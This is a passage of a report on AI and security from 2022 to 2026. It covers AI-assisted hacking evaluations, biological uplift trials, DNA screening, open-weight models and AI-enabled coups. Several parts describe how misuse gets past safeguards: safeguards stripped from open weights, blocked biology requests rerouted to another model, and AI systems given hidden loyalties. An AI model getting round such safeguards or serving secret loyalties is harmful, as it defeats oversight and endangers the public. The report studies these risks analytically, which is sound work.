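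Other companies saw less change. Sophos and Huntress recorded no increase over the previous October. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If Rapid7's experience is typical, the break-ins AI has added so far have mostly been minor.

The figures also measure different things, since some companies counted incidents and others counted requests for help. A victim that one company turns away will probably call another, so the same attack may be counted twice. News of the attacks may also have led more organisations to look for intruders and find them. Even so, attacks very likely did rise, because so many companies in several countries reported increases. It is harder to say how much of the rise AI caused, because the companies did not count attacks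 that used AI separately.

### The UK's hardest test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures what AI models can do under controlled conditions. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run and without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network had fairly strong security, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only eight months earlier, in April.

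GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models. The institute tested them without the safeguards against use in hacking that OpenAI puts on its public versions. No security team monitored the network or tried to remove the intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. All twelve attempts succeeded, but twelve is a small sample. If the true success rate were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would still be about 5% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

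In a different test, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model challenges on real software and hardware. It found large gains but clearer limits.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. But GPT-6 Astra failed every elite challenge, which suggests that the best human specialists still had an advantage in some kinds of work.

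The low cost may matter more than the perfect record. An extortion attempt covers its computing cost, on average, if

chance of being paid × ransom > cost of the attempt

If each attempt costs $168 and the ransom is $75,000, the lowest demand in Anthropic's 2025 case, an attacker would break even if about one attempt in 450 were paid. This leaves out the risk of arrest and the difficulty of laundering the money, and real networks may cost more to attack. But it shows how an attacker could profit while failing nearly every time. When each attempt took days of a skilled person's work, a gang had to choose its targets much more carefully.

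Small groups cannot yet buy what the AI Security Institute tested, because OpenAI's public models have safeguards. How long that lasts depends partly on open-weight models. The institute found that these were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks in 2025, and that the gap has narrowed since.

### Who gained?

Government hackers adopted Artex within months. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it, at least five of them linked to the Chinese or North Korean government. One of the six is Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, before Artex existed. Microsoft says Artex uses familiar techniques and tools, so it has presumably made these groups faster without giving them a new kind of attack.

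Most attackers can therefore do more than before, but it is less clear whether small groups have gained relative to governments. They have probably gained in the number of organisations they can attack, because a tool that does skilled work is most useful to groups with few skilled people. An intelligence agency already employed hundreds of hackers, while the French-speaking activist apparently worked alone.

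Governments keep other advantages. They can pay for more computing, wait months for a result, and protect their hackers from arrest. They can also make better use of what they steal. A criminal who steals the design of a military drone has to find a buyer, while an army can study it for weaknesses. The suspected Russian operator described by Anthropic and the lone activist both used Claude, but the operator got far more valuable material. Two selected cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that giving attackers the same AI tool does not make them equal.

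Governments are also targets. The same technology that helps their intelligence agencies spy abroad exposes their own tax offices, courts and town halls to attack.

### Can familiar defences keep up?

CISA's advice to organisations is mostly the same as before AI: install security updates quickly, connect fewer systems to the internet, require more than a password to log in, and divide networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything. CISA believes that tools such as Artex mainly find the old weaknesses faster. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German authorities issued similar alerts.

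By default, Artex also sends so many requests so quickly that a security team watching for them can notice. The FBI notes that in at least one intrusion, security software blocked its attempts to go deeper into the network. But an attacker may finish before anyone reads the alert, so the FBI now recommends systems that automatically cancel stolen passwords and disconnect affected computers. These systems will sometimes disconnect the wrong computer, which in a hospital might be almost as disruptive as an attack.

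In September, several security specialists made a broader case for established controls in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026). Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He said Amodei had not explained how the swarm would survive or escape the police. This is a fair criticism of that scenario, but criminals can do a great deal of damage without taking over the internet. The specialists were also mainly discussing AI systems that escape their developers' control, and they spoke before the October attacks.

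AI also helps defenders directly by finding flaws for them to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted that good enough tools would favour defence. An early test came in October 2026, when researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws got out early, and some European governments took their sites offline on 21 October, the day the fixes came out. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

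Five days is too short to call this a success. WannaCry hit computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released about two months earlier. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay in installing fixes, which matters more when attackers can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within hours. AI may also shorten the delay by testing and installing updates, but many organisations run old equipment that they cannot easily update.

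A more lasting defence is to prove mathematically that a program does not contain certain kinds of flaw. This used to take too much work for most software. For example, researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found.

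Each proof covers only the properties its writers chose. One, for instance, shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If developers prove enough such properties about widely used code, attackers will have fewer flaws to find, however good their AI models are. But most of the break-ins Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters began with stolen passwords or access keys, which work just as well on software without flaws.

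## AI and the skill barrier to biological weapons, 2022–2026

A hacker can carry out an entire attack from a computer, but making a biological weapon also requires practical laboratory skill. Aum Shinrikyo had money and several years, yet its biological programme failed, mainly because its members lacked skill. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began to ask whether an AI model could make up for that lack of skill. They use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with a model than with what they already had, which in most studies is an ordinary internet connection.

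There are three main kinds of evidence. In knowledge tests, AI models and specialists answer the same questions. Planning trials compare the plans people write with and without a model. In laboratory trials, novices do real but harmless lab work. Models now far outscore specialists on some knowledge tests, but they gave novices little help in the largest laboratory trial.

### What models know

SecureBio, an American non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in experiments, which virologists usually learn to solve from colleagues or from their own mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. According to Bengio and colleagues, that model was OpenAI's o3, and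 it did better than 94% of the experts. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's safety tests.

A model's score doesn't show whether an untrained person could get the same answers from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from this test and seven others, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored specialists working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers.

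The scoring makes the gap between the model and the virologists look wider than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones and no others. On a five-statement question, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22), while someone with 85% accuracy per statement gets it right about 44% of the time. The virologists also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague.

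AI agents might also help untrained people use specialist biology software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. Many chose the right program for a simple job about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most could not run the software correctly every time, and giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

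### What people can plan

The first trials of whether AI models help people plan biological attacks found little benefit. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a RAND trial published the same month, small teams played attackers for up to seven weeks, and judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model.

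Anthropic's 2025 trial found a much larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. But each group had only about eight to ten people, and the margin of error on each average was about 13 points.

A better plan can still fail. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Mythos Preview, participants using the model made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, and none produced a complete plan. Participants using the earlier Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, more than the 5.6 for its predecessor, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

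In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either the new model Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It concluded that neither gave novices material help. The trial only weakly supports that conclusion, because it was small and one result was an outlier. A comparison between two models also can't show how much either helps novices beyond what they could get from the internet alone.

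### What novices can do in a laboratory

Early laboratory studies had at most ten participants. One was a pilot with staff at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). In a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five harmless tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

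Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, as well as the internet. The others could use the internet with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which of the supplied materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

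| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059, just short of significance |
| Success at a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

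There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also raised doubts about how strong the skill barrier is without AI. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, but participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did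 not have to combine the tasks into one project. Aum had to arrange all of this itself while hiding from the police.

The models caused some of the participants' failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, so lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed.

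### Why the studies disagree

Answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than doing the experiment. In a knowledge test, an expert has already noticed the problem and described it precisely, whereas a novice in the lab may not notice that anything is wrong or may not recognise a bad answer. This would explain how the same generation of models could beat virologists on a test and still mislead beginners.

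The studies also describe models of different ages. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, by November 2026 newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and they handled badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial for every new model would be difficult, because it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from late 2026, so the best evidence about practical skill is already out of date.

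There also seems to be no comparable trial with trained biologists. Novices are easier to recruit and there are many more of them, but they are the furthest from being able to make a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mostly information and remain limited by their practical skills, while an organised group could combine that information with its members' expertise and equipment.

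### What AI developers have seen and done

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter rules that it calls AI Safety Level 3. That summer, OpenAI activated its "High capability" safeguards for the first time, for ChatGPT Agent. Both companies use filters that block requests and answers that seem related to biological weapons. Such filters work only while a company controls access to its model, and it gives up that control when it releases the model's weights.

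Anthropic has since become more worried. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, with strong biology filters, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", including capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic was more cautious, saying only that it could no longer be sure its models were below the level of serious concern.

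Anthropic's report describes five cases in which working scientists, several of them with state support, used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

- In one case the filters blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers, whose developer then sent such questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
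- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus. The filters on stronger models confined this work to two weak ones, which gave mostly clerical help.
- In a third case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone strengthen one.
- Two researchers worked on toxins, mainly with medical aims. The filters let most of this through by design, because they target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

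Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgements.

None of the five cases involved a terrorist group or a novice. If these cases are representative, AI has so far helped researchers who already had laboratories more than it has helped small groups acquire a new capability. But they are selected examples from one company, and the selection would have left out novices whom the filters stopped at the first question.

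Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably distinguish harmful purposes from medical ones, and that developers should limit advanced biology capabilities to users whose identity and institution they have checked. This would probably make misuse harder, but it would also give universities and drug companies a tool that independent scientists might struggle to get.

### Screening orders for DNA

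An attacker with a good plan still needs physical material. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, as the point where a digital design becomes physical, and so a natural place for a check. A seller can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Many of the largest sellers have done this voluntarily since 2009.

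Governments have been slow to require DNA sellers to screen orders. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen, but the rule did not cover privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill introduced in 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require sellers to screen. The European Commission proposed a similar requirement in December 2025, while Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In *Anthropic report* (September 2026), the physician Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection.

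Screening has technical gaps too. The software mostly flags sequences that resemble known hazards, and AI design tools can produce sequences that work in a similar way but look different. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that they had found this weakness and worked with screening companies on a fix before publishing. The fix caught most but not all of the worrying designs. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so an outside seller may never see the order. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies would address this, but it would also hinder some ordinary research.

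Screening works best alongside other protections. Researchers have already used AI to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone shows that AI can help produce an effective weapon.

### How large is the risk?

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presented estimates from 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

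| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 14%. The experts thought safeguards and screening together could remove most of the added risk. But most of them had not expected AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, and o3 had done so by April 2025.

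That reason alone does not justify adopting the 1.5% figure. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, using a slightly broader definition of a disaster. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, although AI had already passed the test that the earlier group expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The forecasters may not have known about o3's result, or they may have thought the test less important than the earlier group did.

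The forecasters also overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk to 0.2%, and expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

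These figures are informed guesses about an event with almost no track record. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The forecasts are more useful for comparing protections than for establishing how high the risk is.

### Does AI help the defence as much?

AI that might help an attacker can also help scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and drugs. Bengio and colleagues think this defensive use is likely to be a key protection, especially while safeguards on models remain imperfect. Defenders also have far more laboratories, trained staff and money than any terrorist group, so they should make better use of the same model.

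The main objection is that defence is slower. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time, so an AI that designed the vaccine in minutes would hardly have brought authorisation forward. AI also seems to speed up attackers' planning more than their laboratory work, but attackers do not need the billions of doses that Sotos thought defenders might.

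Earlier detection could help more than faster design. If cases double every week, spotting an outbreak four weeks sooner means starting the response with a sixteenth as many infections. Health officials could begin isolating patients and tracing their contacts without waiting for a vaccine. Drugs that work against many viruses would also save time if governments paid for them before an outbreak.

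## Does AI spread power or concentrate it? 2022–2026

AI that helps hackers or biologists could strengthen small groups or the governments and companies that oppose them. Much depends on who has the best models and the means to use them. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, some writers have expected advanced AI to reach almost everyone, while others have expected a few companies and governments to keep most of its benefits, and both sides can cite the falling cost of AI as evidence.

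### Two effects of falling costs

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Each dollar buys more of it every year, and developers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data instead of compute.

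Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and the cost of training its equal falls to a third each year. After t years, the cost is

$100 million / 3^t

That is about $11 million after two years and $0.4 million after five. The cost of training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-3 fell at roughly this rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

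The same savings help whoever trained the original model. The table compares a small developer that spends $1 million on each model with a leader that spends $100 million.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | What $1 million buys, at the original prices | What $100 million buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million of training | $100 million of training |
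| 2 | $11 million | $9 million | $900 million |
| 5 | $0.4 million | $243 million | $24.3 billion |

The small developer catches up with the original model after a little over four years, but by then the leader has a better one and still has a hundred times as much compute. The small developer's models improve greatly, but it stays four years behind as long as both budgets remain the same. If the leader also triples its spending every year, the lag grows by six months a year. OpenAI's spending rose almost that fast between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, though no company can keep this up forever.

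The leader's advantage can also shrink. Extra compute usually brings smaller and smaller improvements, and some tasks have a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so further improvement hardly matters. Similarly, an attacker with enough skill to carry out an attack gains little from having more, and the leader's more advanced model does not by itself protect a hospital that isn't using it. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a slight lead can decide who wins.

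The calculation assumes that all developers train their own models, but most people and groups use somebody else's. The price of using a model has also fallen, and it has fallen fastest for the newest capabilities. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that it fell 31-fold a year for the highest level of performance on a difficult science test, but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

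A group that downloads an open-weight model does not have to pay to train its own. To measure how far such models trail the best closed ones, researchers take an open model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached that score. The main estimates come from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI; *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute; and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 tests.

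| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

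The private tests are probably the better guide to real work, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. The LessWrong analysis finds that it has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. AISI finds that the lag in hacking has shrunk since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months.

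A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. In a test reported in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the closed model GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues and the best open model found 51%. Six open models together found fewer than GPT-6 Astra alone. On the serious issues, though, the best open model found 42 of 47 and GPT-6 Astra 45. The best open and closed models are also nearly level on the cybersecurity benchmark in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which includes writing rules to detect attacks. An open model can therefore be good enough for a particular job even if it is clearly worse overall.

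These figures cover only levels that open models have already reached, so they don't show when an open model will match today's leader. They also mostly exclude models that companies use internally before release. Counting those would make the lag longer.

A group that downloads an AI model still needs hardware to run it. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A group can rent that many chips, and smaller models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

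### Copying from a stronger model

Open models stay close to closed ones partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A developer that has paid for a difficult answer can reuse it as often as it likes. But distillation cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs chips.

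On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers to hide who was querying the models. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. If so, the figure greatly understates what a developer would have to spend to reach the same level without copying a leading model.

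The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. The Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking distillers. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios similarly suggested in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that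 abilities gained through distillation might not last. Blocking would achieve less if distillation is only one factor among several. Distillation is a better way to follow a leader than to overtake one, because developers who rely too heavily on it would be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned.

### American firms and Chinese models

The best open models are Chinese, and American companies use them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading closed models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its AI assistant, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

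The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China warn in a joint report (2026) that American companies' use of Chinese AI models could repeat the history of Huawei. Its cheap equipment spread through American phone networks before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it, along with equipment from ZTE, another Chinese company. DoorDash estimates that replacing one of its Chinese models would take six months. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Airbnb runs its copies of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba cannot switch them off the way SpaceX could switch off Starlink in Ukraine.

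American companies depend much more on future versions. The committees report that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, open models could fall further behind within months, and small groups around the world would be worse off. The spread of AI to small groups currently depends on a few large companies choosing to give their models away.

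### What happens to safeguards

Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer filter answers, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people with the weights can often undo that training. The House committees put the cost of removing safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars, and refusals barely slowed AISI's tests of open models.

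Publishing weights is also irreversible. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can leave it out of the next version but cannot remove it from copies people have already downloaded. Openness has benefits too. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and safety researchers can examine how the model works.

### The case that AI concentrates power

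A copy of a model is only one of the things needed to benefit from AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A company with enough chips can run a huge number of copies at once, so a small group might have one capable digital worker where a large company or government has millions. AI use is also uneven, with more than half the population using it in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

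Rulers could also gain power over their own people. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies, rather than insurgents.

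Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to fight for them and run the government, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Tilly's early modern kings similarly had to grant rights to subjects whose taxes and service they needed. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer needs their consent.

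Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a plot. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so the systems seem to serve everyone until the plotters need them. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

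The argument is plausible, but it remains a forecast about systems that outperform the best human experts in these fields. Replacing an army would also take more than software, because somebody has to maintain vehicles and hold ground, which drones cannot do. Courts, legislatures and rival companies might have powerful AI too. But even a short lead could be dangerous, because an open model that arrives a few months later is little protection against a coup that takes three days.

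Surveillance needs less advanced technology. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers, together roughly one for every sixty people. With software that transcribes calls, recognises faces and summarises messages, a government can do much of that work without recruiting neighbours, who sometimes talk or change sides. Dissidents can use AI too, but they do not have the government's cameras, records or police. Critics saw the same danger of tyranny in Bostrom's plan for policing everyone.

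Companies can check a government's power by refusing to help it, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, much as soldiers can by refusing orders. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and switching suppliers is much easier than replacing an army.

### Large and small powers

AI could also move power between states. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine because it improves many activities and is not itself a weapon. He argues that its effect on the balance of power depends largely on where the most useful military applications come from.

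If military applications of AI come from commercial products, they should spread quickly, and the first country to adopt them will not keep its advantage for long. Small, rich countries could gain most, because machines would make up for their lack of soldiers. If the best applications need enormous computing power or have no civilian market, large powers should stay ahead for longer. In both cases, armed forces have to change how they train and organise, so a country can buy the technology without getting much use from it.

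Drones fit the first case, since Ukraine has built guidance software and cheap interceptors using commercial parts. The most advanced AI models fit the second, because very few countries have companies that can afford to train them. AI may therefore help medium-sized countries on the battlefield while leaving them dependent on American or Chinese models. Horowitz was writing about states, so neither outcome would show that power is moving to small groups.

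### How both can happen at once

The earlier calculation shows how AI can spread power and concentrate it at the same time. Once the small developer matches the original model, it can cause any harm that model makes possible, even though the leader still has far more compute. A group needs a fixed level of AI capability to cause a given harm, but its ability to compete with a government or large company depends on how its compute compares with theirs.

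An extortionist needs only one weak network, but protecting every hospital in a health service takes staff, money and authority over thousands of computers, as well as a good AI model. Large organisations are better placed to use AI for work like this, and for running factories, collecting taxes or making vaccines. The spread of attacks may also increase the power of governments and big security companies, if people turn to them for protection.

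Physical work also limits what small groups gain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the expected harm from terrorism into three factors:

attempt rate × success rate × severity

They think AI will probably raise the first two by helping people plan. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still has to carry out the plan in the physical world. They also find that fighters have so far taken human skills from war zones, such as using drones, and not knowledge of AI.

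Several kinds of evidence would help to show which tendency is stronger.

| What to watch | Sign that power is spreading | Sign that power is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' lag on private tests | It shrinks | It grows |
| The largest companies' and states' share of compute | It falls | It rises |
| Attacks by groups without a state sponsor | They do damage that once took a state | They become more numerous but stay small |
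| Orders that soldiers or officials refuse | Refusal still stops the ruler | AI carries out the orders |

A thousand minor break-ins would not show that small groups had caught up with states, so counting attacks is not enough. Power could also remain concentrated despite a shrinking lag if a few companies owned most of the chips. The third row matters most for the claim that destructive capability is spreading. The evidence so far is mixed, since a lone activist has stolen records from several political parties, but government hackers have taken more valuable material.

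### Restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a non-proliferation policy, modelled partly on the nuclear one, to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country dominance.

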